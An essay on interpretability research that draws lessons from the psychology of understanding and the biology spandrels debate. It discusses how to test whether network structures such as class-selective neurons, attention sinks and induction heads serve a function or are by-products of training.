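Interpretability is full of labels and lower-level detail. Suppose someone explains a model's refusal by saying that its "refusal direction" was active. If researchers found that direction by looking for whatever is active when the model refuses, the explanation mostly restates that the model refused. It becomes more informative if they can say what activates the direction, or show that removing it stops the refusals. Encouragingly, experts in neuroscience resisted irrelevant neuroscience, but they could draw on established knowledge about the brain, and nobody has comparable knowledge of large language models.

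A sudden insight can make a claim more believable too. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to rate the truth of statements that each contained a scrambled word. People gave higher ratings when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false, and especially when they reported an "aha" moment. Solving an anagram shows what the statement says but not whether it is true. A researcher who makes sense of confusing activations may have a similar "aha" moment and could take it as confirmation. Other research suggests that solutions to puzzles are more often correct when they arrive with an "aha", but the feeling can also carry over to a claim that the person has not checked.

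### Whether the feeling of understanding is evidence

In 2002 the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, even though people treat it as a cue that they have found the right one. He argued that hindsight bias and overconfidence routinely produce the feeling whether or not the explanation is accurate, and that the history of science contains many false theories that people felt they understood. A correct explanation, in his account, may also fail to produce the feeling. On this view, an explanation is good because it is accurate, and the feeling has value only when the explanation is accurate anyway.

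The philosopher Henk de Regt answered in 2004 that Trout had dismissed too much. He defended a practical kind of understanding, roughly the ability to use a theory to build explanations. Scientists need this ability, and a theory that no one finds intelligible is hard to use. De Regt's argument defends a skill and not a feeling, so Trout's criticism of the feeling still stands, but the skill has the advantage that other people can test it.

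Stephen Grimm (2009) argued that the feeling that an explanation fits can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are accurate. When a mechanic feels that an explanation of an engine fault fits, that is some evidence for the explanation, because the mechanic knows a lot about engines. This seems right, but it doesn't help interpretability researchers much, because their background beliefs about how large models work are often in doubt. The psychologist Alison Gopnik described the feeling as a reward that drives people to look for explanations. It could motivate them well even if the explanations that produced it were often wrong.

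A reward can also end the search too early, as in the myopia Roese and Vohs describe. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, see the same danger for scientists. They also warn that people can understand something other than what they set out to explain. For example, people may think they know how memories form because they know the anatomy of the hippocampus, the brain region needed for it. Knowing which layer of a network stores a fact could mislead people in the same way.

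Getting the right answer doesn't prove that you understand it either. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a dice problem that Isaac Newton solved in the 1690s. He had to work out whether the most likely result was at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, which has a chance of about 67%, compared with about 62% and 60% for the others. But his verbal explanation was faulty and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

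Heck (2026) objects in a reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, that all explanations are incomplete, so calling every incomplete one an illusion is too broad. Heck would keep the word for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how little it covers. This standard is more useful for interpretability. A partial account of a circuit is not an illusion if the researchers say which inputs it covers, but it is if they mistake it for an account of the whole behaviour.

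### Overtrust among people who use interpretability tools

Most of the evidence so far comes from people judging trivia, faces and psychology. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists instead. They observed 11 looking for common problems in a model with two tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study predates today's language models, and the tools did not examine a network's internal parts.

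Later experiments found that explanations can make people trust a model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people making decisions with advice from an AI system were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not it was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

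Explanations don't always have this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the system's answer much easier to check. When the explanation barely reduced the effort of checking, people tended not to check. A feature's label is more like the second case, because it is quick to read but checking it means reading many passages, including ones on which the feature is inactive.

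## The spandrels debate and testable hypotheses about function

Evolutionary biologists have argued since the 1970s about explanations that are easy to invent and that few people check. Many traits look as if they exist for a purpose, and a biologist who already knows the trait can usually think of a purpose for it, much as an interpretability researcher can usually think of a use for a neuron. Biologists disagreed about whether such explanations were hypotheses or only stories, and the debate led them to say more exactly what someone who claims a trait has a function must show.

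### San Marco and the argument of 1979

The debate takes its name from St Mark's Basilica in Venice (San Marco in Italian), whose central dome rests on four round arches. A tapering, roughly triangular surface fills each gap between neighbouring arches. Each surface is covered by a mosaic in which an evangelist sits in the wide upper part and, below him, a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow part. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, called the spaces spandrels. They argued that putting a dome on four arches always creates four such spaces, and that the artists made good use of them. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might instead think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

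The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake by assuming that each trait is an adaptation, meaning that natural selection built it for its current use. They compared such biologists to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses were made to carry spectacles.

In Gould and Lewontin's account, a biologist first divides an organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some use. If a trait looks badly designed, the biologist calls it a trade-off that allows something better elsewhere in the body, so selection explains both good and bad design. Dividing the organism into traits can also go wrong. The human chin, for example, may only result from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, in which case it makes little sense to ask what the chin by itself is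 for.

When one adaptive story fails, biologists tend to replace it with another. They once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that the edges worked as a sieve to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer idea might be right, but they objected that the failure of the first had not made anyone wonder whether the zigzag had any function at all.

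Their most detailed example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the males at two nests were away, Barash placed a stuffed male nearby, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their mates. By the third time, they had almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash explained that a rival could father the young before the eggs were laid but not after, so it made sense for the males to become less aggressive.

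Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the dummy was harmless. Both their explanation and Barash's predict the decline, so the decline can't favour either. Barash had not run a test that could distinguish them, such as showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. His explanation predicts a weak reaction in that case, while theirs predicts a strong one.

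Another team later repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates after meeting the dummy. The team speculated that replacement females are scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. As in Lazarsfeld's example of the soldiers, opposite results each received a plausible explanation, but the bluebird researchers offered theirs in earnest.

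### Other reasons a trait might exist

One of several alternatives Gould and Lewontin listed is genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance. Even a helpful new variant usually disappears. If it improves reproduction by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s, so a variant with a 1% advantage has about a 98% chance of dying out. Harmful variants can also spread by luck, especially in small populations. A biologist therefore can't assume that a useful trait was bound to evolve, or that a trait found in every member of a species must be useful.

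Another alternative is correlated growth, in which selection on one trait also changes a second. Among adults of the same warm-blooded species, brain size tends to be proportional to body size raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. Several biologists, including Gould, had proposed adaptive reasons for this. But Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone gives a power of about 0.35, so the pattern may not need an adaptive explanation specific to brain size. This is good evidence for a by-product because it shows that selection on something else would be enough to produce the trait.

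Development also limits what selection can do. Early stages of an embryo are hard to change, probably because small errors disrupt everything that comes later. Some useful traits need no selection. Corals often have shapes that suit the local current because the current moulds them as they grow. In other cases, selection explains why a trait exists but not why it takes one form rather than another. On windy Bahamian coasts, *Cerion* land snails have white, thick, squat shells, and populations develop these shells through 12 different combinations of growth patterns. Which combination an island has may be an accident of history.

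The San Marco case represents a trait that found a use only after it existed. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may be another example. A museum label that Gould and Lewontin quote suggests they may have helped the animal get up from lying down. Even if they did, this wouldn't explain why they shrank from the longer front legs of its ancestors, because they could have acquired that use at any time after they shrank. The shrinking may have been a side effect of the head and hind legs growing larger.

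In *Exaptation* (1982), Gould and Vrba pointed out that biologists had been using "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, however it arose. They kept the word for the first kind and introduced "exaptation" for features that are useful now but that selection did not build for that use. Feathers are a standard example, since they existed before flight. A by-product may have no use, or it may become an exaptation, as the spaces at San Marco did once they had mosaics on them.

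### Replies from biologists

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1983) called the attack on unsupported explanations "fully justified" and agreed that biologists had underestimated chance. But he saw nothing wrong with trying a second hypothesis after the first one fails, because every science does this. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. Asking what a part is for has also led to discoveries. William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves.

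Mayr went further and argued that biologists should call a trait a product of chance only after every attempt to explain it by selection has failed, because they can show that selection would favour a trait but can almost never prove that it arose by chance. This is the weakest part of his reply. Gould and Lewontin had already observed that people can always invent another adaptive story, so the attempts might never end. The mouse experiments also show that a by-product explanation can have its own evidence, so biologists can accept one without first ruling out every other explanation.

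Part of the disagreement is about words. Mayr held that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all ultimately rest on natural selection and are legitimate forms of the adaptationist programme. If selection for larger bodies also enlarged the brain, both sides would agree about what happened to the brain, but Mayr could call the explanation adaptationist, while Gould and Lewontin would call it an alternative to an adaptationist one.

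The biologist John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1978. These models calculate which available option would bring an animal the greatest gain, and biologists compare the result with what the animal does. Maynard Smith argued that biologists who test such a model are testing particular claims about what the options are, what drawbacks each has and what selection favours. They are not testing whether nature optimises, which the model assumes. His argument answers the charge that adaptationists never test anything. But it also concedes that they do not test selection itself, which is close to Gould and Lewontin's complaint, and Maynard Smith accepted that the search for functions could turn into a test of ingenuity.

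Queller (1995) replied to Gould and Lewontin's 1979 article with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. He made the serious claim that adaptive "stories" are hypotheses and that testing them takes time. He admitted that biologists studying social behaviour in the 1970s had sometimes rushed out hypotheses with little regard for evidence. But he thought that many of these hypotheses had since passed their tests, and that Gould and Lewontin's alternative programme had produced no comparable run of discoveries. He also noted that many papers citing the 1979 article mention its alternatives, reject them for the case at hand and settle on adaptation. That could mean that the alternatives usually fail, or that authors mention them as a formality.

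Queller's other complaint was that Gould and Lewontin had won readers over with style. He pointed out that Pangloss is a poor example of an adaptationist, because Pangloss explains his venereal disease as a by-product of getting chocolate from the Americas. Comparing adaptationists to Pangloss is still memorable, and people may find an argument more convincing because it is memorable.

### Whether the spandrels are spandrels

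In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) disputed biology's best-known example of a by-product, the spandrels of San Marco. His lesser objection was that the curved surfaces there are pendentives, whereas an architect's spandrel is the flat area between an arch and the rectangular frame around it. His more serious objection was that, although something has to fill the corners under a dome, builders knew ways of doing it without pendentives. He argued that the builders of San Marco chose pendentives partly because they offer good surfaces for mosaics, which would make them closer to an adaptation than a by-product.

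Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, answered that he and Lewontin had been talking about the number of spaces and their roughly triangular shape. Four arches under a dome leave four such spaces, whatever the builders put in them. He proposed using "spandrel" for any space left over in this way. One of his biological examples is the hollow that forms along the axis of a snail's shell as it coils. A few species brood their eggs in the hollow, but most snails that have one do not, so brooding is unlikely to be why it exists.

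Gould's answer works for the number of spaces and their general shape, but Dennett's objection may still hold for the exact curve of the surface. So whether the pendentives are by-products depends on which property we mean.

A later criticism concerns this choice of what to count as a trait. Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, credits Gould and Lewontin with a major advance in method. Selection needs variation, so it could be a serious error to call a trait an adaptation if it can't vary, and their article led biologists to study how development limits variation. But Olson denies that "architectural constraints" exist. One way to see the difficulty is that anyone who has described the arches and the dome has already described the gap between two arches. The gap isn't a separate part of the building that the arches could constrain in the way a wall constrains a plant. The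 chin raises the same problem. *Adaptationism and trait individuation* notes that sexual selection has probably affected the chin's shape, which would make it an adaptation under some definitions, while the jutting bone may be a by-product of changes elsewhere in the skull and jaw.

### Why dung flies mate for 36 minutes

Geoff Parker's work on yellow dung flies is an example of an adaptive hypothesis that can be proved wrong. Females lay their eggs on fresh cow dung, where males wait for them. After mating, the male guards the female while she lays. Most females have already mated with another male, but the last male fertilises about 80% of the eggs because his sperm displaces much of the sperm already there. Parker interrupted matings at different times and found that a longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before.

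The cost of a longer mating is the time a male could have spent finding another female. On average, searching and guarding take 156 minutes, so a male that mates for c minutes has a full cycle of 156 + c minutes. If G(c) is the number of eggs he fertilises, his rate of success is

G(c) / (156 + c).

Parker and R. A. Stuart assumed that selection favours the males with the highest rate. That rate peaks when G′(c) = G(c) / (156 + c), which means that a male should leave when one more minute would bring him fewer eggs than his average per minute. A male maximising only the eggs he gets from the present female would stay much longer. Real matings last about 36 minutes, compared with the model's prediction of 41 minutes as reported in *Optimality Explanations* (Rice, 2012) and 42 as reported in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020).

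Parker knew the real figure before he built the model, so its answer was not an advance prediction. But the 156 minutes and the shape of the curve came from separate measurements, which left him little room to adjust the answer. The model could easily have given 10 minutes or two hours.

The gap of five or six minutes is harder to interpret. It may make little difference to a male's success. Suppose G(c) follows the curve 1 − e^(−kc), a common way to describe diminishing returns, with k set at 0.0635 so that the best time is 41 minutes. A male that stops at 36 minutes then does only about 0.5% worse than one that stops at 41, so selection would only weakly favour the longer time. The model may also leave out something that reduces a male's success. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* explains that biologists should expect a perfect match only under strong assumptions, including that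 selection is the only evolutionary factor at work and that it has had enough time. We can't tell from the gap alone which of these explanations is right.

The close match doesn't prove the explanation either. Rice argues that a model can predict correctly without representing what produced the behaviour, so biologists need independent reasons to believe its assumptions. Parker's model assumed, for example, that copulation time is heritable, but as the philosopher Elliott Sober notes, it included no evidence of a gene for the trait.

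Later work supplied some of the missing support. The model correctly predicts that small males mate for longer, because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and guard a female. But its predicted times for very small males were much too long. The model had assumed that new sperm pushes old sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Studies of tissue and of labelled sperm then showed that sperm first enters another chamber and that the female's movements carry it into storage. With this correction, the predictions came close to the observed times for males of every size.

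Biologists kept the adaptive explanation and changed the details after it failed. This could look like the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised, but they had separate evidence for the change. Researchers could have looked at the tissue and found that sperm went straight into storage.

A test on the same flies failed to separate two explanations. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to know whether females favour the sperm of larger males. They stopped every mating at 20 minutes to make the comparison fair, and larger males still tended to father more of the young. But larger males transfer sperm faster, so they had transferred more of it by then. Simmons and colleagues conclude that this is the simpler explanation and that the females need not have favoured any male's sperm.

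### Cutting and gluing widowbird tails

Experiments that change a trait can distinguish between explanations for it when observation can't. Male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya have tails about half a metre long, while females look like ordinary dull weaverbirds. Charles Darwin proposed that ornaments like this evolve because females prefer them. A rival explanation is that long tails help males compete for territory. Finding that long-tailed males have more mates would not decide between these explanations, and the pattern might also arise because healthier males have both longer tails and more mates.

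Malte Andersson therefore shortened some males' tails and lengthened others with superglue. He told Sridhar (2017) in an interview, *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he first planned only one control group, of males that he caught and ringed. He then worried that cutting and gluing might have an effect of its own, so he added a second control group, whose tails he cut and glued back together at normal length.

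Andersson measured each male's success by searching the grass in his territory for nests. According to *Stanford University's Sexual Selection*, the groups had not differed significantly before the experiment. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Andersson (1982) also reported in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* that males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the rival explanation that long tails help males hold territory.

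The experiment has limits, some of which Andersson mentions. He had no DNA tests to show who had fathered the young, and he could not find out why females prefer long tails. Holding a territory is also only one sign of success against other males. He concluded that female preferences *maintain* the long tail. This claim is about what the tail does now and leaves open how it first began to lengthen.

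### What each kind of claim has to show

Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002), in *Adaptationism*, set out the kinds of evidence biologists can use to identify an adaptation. One kind is comparison between species. Mayr describes how unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host have separately evolved similar bristles, which suggests the bristles suit the host's hair. Agreement with an optimality model is another, as with the dung flies. Higher reproductive success is a third, but it can mislead, because a trait can help today without having evolved for that purpose, and one that did evolve for a purpose may no longer help. *Special design's centuries of success* (2002), a commentary on the article, adds that anyone using this evidence has to control for everything else that affects reproduction.

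The standard many biologists trust most is special design, which *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation* (Schmitt and Pilcher, 2004) traces to a 1966 book by George Williams. It requires a trait to fit a function so well, and in so many details, that chance or a side effect would be an unlikely explanation. For example, the eye has a transparent lens, a pupil that adjusts to light and a light-sensitive surface where the image forms. Selection for sight would explain why these parts occur together, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

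A biologist needs evidence about a trait's history as well as its present use to call it an exaptation. The trait must have existed before it acquired the use, and selection must not have built it for that use. If selection later reshaped the trait, the modifications are adaptations even if the original trait was not. The uneven vanes of a bird's wing feather, for example, look like a modification for flight.

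Andrews and colleagues require biologists to test and reject adaptive explanations one by one before calling a trait a by-product. This is reasonable for explanations that someone has proposed, but requiring biologists to reject every one that anyone might think of would repeat Mayr's mistake and make adaptation the default conclusion. Biologists should also be able to say what the trait is a by-product of, and to show that the two change together, as brain and body size did in the mice. In a related criticism, LaMunyon and Shackelford (2002) argue that tests should look for results that contradict a hypothesis as well as results that fit it, and that biologists must consider both adaptive and non-adaptive explanations.

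Schaller (2002), in *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven*, argues that in psychology an adaptive explanation of something everyone already knows has limited value, and that a useful research programme has to lead to new discoveries. The flea research meets a similar demand, because the bristles match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can look at a newly discovered flea and correctly describe features of its host.

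Both sides of the debate accept that a proposed function is better supported when it predicts something its rivals do not. Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would object much less to adaptive explanations if a failed test could lead biologists to reject them, and Mayr replied that in most cases it could. Gould and Lewontin also tell a story about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who was sure that the ridges on fingertips exist to protect the delicate sweat gland openings between them. The scientist Francis Galton told him that the argument was beautiful but the openings are on top of the ridges. They use the story to mock reasoning from purpose, but Spencer's idea was a better hypothesis than many because it implied where the openings would be, which Galton could check.

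## Telling function from by-product in a trained network

A researcher can be as wrong about why a neuron or an attention head exists as Spencer was about the ridges on fingertips. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) compares the problem to evolution. The title is her name for studying a finished network without looking at how it changed during training.

Saphra opens with the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest felt honoured and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Watching the bird feed the chick doesn't refute this belief. She argues that without considering how cuckoos evolved, people would have struggled to see that the bird was being tricked.

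A structure in a trained network may have been useful only early in training, which would make it vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may also be a side effect that was never useful. Vestigial structures are plausible because networks change so much as they train. Early on, a language model behaves much like a table of common short word sequences, and it learns more complex patterns later.

Saphra nearly made the mistake herself. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, and the trained models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in its cluster, but one cluster might only have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Copies saved during training showed that models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved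 to a better cluster.

### Three questions about a part

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. It helps to ask separately what a part does now, whether the behaviour needs it, and why training produced it, because the answers can differ. For example, a neuron might reliably respond to French text in a model that would write French equally well without it, and training might have produced the neuron for some other reason.

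"Needs" is also ambiguous. A finished network may depend on a part because the other parts adjusted to it, even if a network trained without that part would have done just as well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make this point about ablation, which removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it and so can't show whether the network had to learn what the neuron does. Ablation can also miss a property that matters if other neurons compensate for the removed one, as they may have done for the neuron that responded to sentiment.

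### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Some differences between training and evolution make the researcher's job easier. Researchers can retrain a network with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the widowbird without choosy females. They also know the objective exactly, because they wrote the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces, while biologists studying dung flies had to assume what selection favoured. But knowing the loss function isn't enough to work out what a particular neuron contributes to reducing the error.

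A more basic difference is that gradient descent, the standard training method, has no population of competing organisms. A trait spreads by natural selection because organisms that have it leave more offspring than those that don't. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a single network repeatedly, each time to reduce the loss on the latest batch of data. So saying that training "selected" a neuron can only mean that reducing the loss pushed the weights towards it. Genetic drift has no exact counterpart either, though the random starting weights and the order of the data also introduce chance, and researchers can vary both to see how the result changes.

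Saphra accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution and that causal claims need interventions. She also accepts that some simple claims need no training history, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present.

### Tests that use the training process

The easiest test is to repeat an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. If a structure produces a behaviour, the two should arise together. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tried this on BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some of BERT's attention heads mainly connect words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. In all three training runs, this pattern appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model began to improve sharply on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

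This timing is suggestive, but two things can also arise together because they share a cause. Chen and colleagues therefore retrained BERT with an extra term in the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(x, y).

Here L₀ is the usual loss, and γ(x, y) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words x and y. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, networks trained with the penalty scored 0.67 on BLiMP, compared with 0.74 for ordinary ones. Their loss on ordinary text was also worse, at 2.02 instead of 1.77.

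Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP, so networks without the pattern still learned a good deal of grammar. Rewarding the pattern didn't raise the BLiMP score and made the loss much worse (2.39). The penalty also discourages the network from attending to words that help it predict the missing one, and losing that information could hurt performance even if the pattern were unimportant.

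Researchers can also train many networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and data order, and check whether a given ability is stronger in networks with more of a given structure. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation for BERT. This doesn't have to contradict the suppression result, because every ordinary run developed the pattern, and more of it may not help beyond some threshold.

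*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) made fuller use of seeds by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and that the brackets nest properly. The networks then judged new strings on which the rules disagreed. Networks with heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But ablation showed that some kinds of these heads had been working against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted its use. A correlation across seeds can therefore reveal a real link between a structure and a behaviour even when the structure doesn't produce the behaviour.

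The same experiment also found what is probably a leftover from earlier in training. A few one-layer networks judged the new strings only by their first bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the strings that should be rejected, and the networks were at least 99% accurate. Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues suggest that an early circuit had survived, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a vestigial circuit can still affect a network's output when the inputs change.

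All the networks with this shortcut had trained without weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights. This illustrates the remaining test, which is to change the architecture or training method and see whether the structure still forms. If the structure disappears but the behaviour stays, the behaviour didn't need it, and the setting that was changed helps explain why the structure formed.

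Retraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use small networks. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints saved during training, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

### Class-selective neurons

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others. It is natural to assume that a network recognises cats by means of its cat neurons. Researchers measure this selectivity with an index:

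SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated neurons in trained networks to test whether the more selective ones mattered more. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

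Leavitt and Morcos then tested whether networks have to learn selectivity in the first place. They added the average index to the loss, with a setting that let them push selectivity up or down, and trained 20 networks for each value. The results for lower selectivity depended on the network:

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
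| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | fell by 0.5% |

Reducing ResNet18's selectivity below about 0.10 harmed its performance, and the harm grew as selectivity fell further. Increasing selectivity harmed performance in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted to combinations of neurons, where the single-neuron index would miss it, and found that it had fallen there too.

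It is odd that networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the reason in the training history of ResNet-50, a larger classifier. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, the first pass through the training images. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

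They next penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the start of training left the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after one epoch or later. The harm therefore depends on when the penalty starts, though the penalty may still disrupt a network with random weights for reasons unrelated to selectivity. When they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

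Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from the start of training, when they were useful. They speculate that the network behaves almost like a single layer at that stage, so later layers can pass along rough predictions from earlier ones. In the last layers, selective neurons remain important, as one would expect close to the output.

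Saphra cited this research in the Quanta interview but overgeneralized it. She said that if you prevent a network from developing highly selective neurons, "its performance actually improves". Only one of the three networks in the 2020 paper improved, and only when the researchers reduced selectivity without removing it. ResNet20 did no better with less selectivity, and VGG16 did slightly worse. In ResNet-50, strongly suppressing selectivity from the start hurt performance, and a mild penalty made little difference.

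Her broader claim, that such neurons may be vestigial, fits the evidence better, at least outside the last layers, provided "vestigial" doesn't imply that they were never useful. Someone who had ablated neurons only in a fully trained ResNet-50 could easily have concluded that selectivity in its middle layers was a side effect with no role, when in fact it had a role during the first epoch.

### Attention sinks

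In most language models, many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Some papers treat sinks as useful and others as a by-product of softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into attention weights. If a head gives token j the score s_j, the weight on that token is

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

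These weights always add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. With four tokens and equal scores, it blends a quarter of each into its output. If the first token instead scores 5 points higher than the others, it gets about 98% of the attention. The head then adds almost nothing if the vector it reads from the first token is close to zero.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the vectors that heads read from the first token are indeed unusually small. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in one of Meta's Llama 3 models had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% did on random tokens, so the first token's meaning can't explain the sinks.

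They also retrained small models of about 60 million parameters under different conditions. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into training, and were weaker with low learning rates. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%, while the loss on new text got slightly worse. So more sinks don't necessarily make a better model, although weight decay also affects much else. In the most telling experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token separately, so the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1. No sinks formed, even in models with a billion parameters.

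Later papers have tried other replacements, such as the modified softmax in *Softpick* (2025), which removes sinks without adding parameters. But *Softpick* also describes work by Barbero and colleagues, who argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing, which stops information from different tokens from mixing too much. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the case for usefulness precise for a task in which a model has to combine information from the text when it meets a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. It proves that a softmax model needs a sink to do this, while a model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, does not.

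*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, attributes sinks to the same constraint and describes heads as learning to get around it by doing nothing. The two views are therefore compatible, since being able to add nothing is useful to a head and softmax is why the head needs a sink to do it. Usefulness better explains what a sink does now, while softmax better explains why training produced it. In the terms of the spandrels debate, a sink is closer to a workaround for a design flaw than to the space left over between two arches, because training seems to have built it for a purpose.

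Sinks also show why two things appearing together is weak evidence that one explains the other. They usually occur alongside massive activations, a few values in the network that are far larger than the rest, and some researchers have explained one by the other. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* describes a 2026 study in which the sinks remained after the massive activations were suppressed by changing how the network normalises its vectors.

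### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, the head attends to that "Potter" when "Harry" comes up again and makes "Potter" more likely as the next word. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that beyond such copying, these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, which is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt, for example by picking up a new task from a few examples.

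As part of their evidence, Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads appear suddenly during training, at the same point that models become better at using earlier text. They measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In small models, ablating induction heads also reduced the difference between the two losses.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, a rival explanation for in-context learning. Function vector heads carry a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they gave models examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how far this restored the right answer. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion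 parameters.

The top 2% of heads of each kind hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector score. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that summarise the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial harm.

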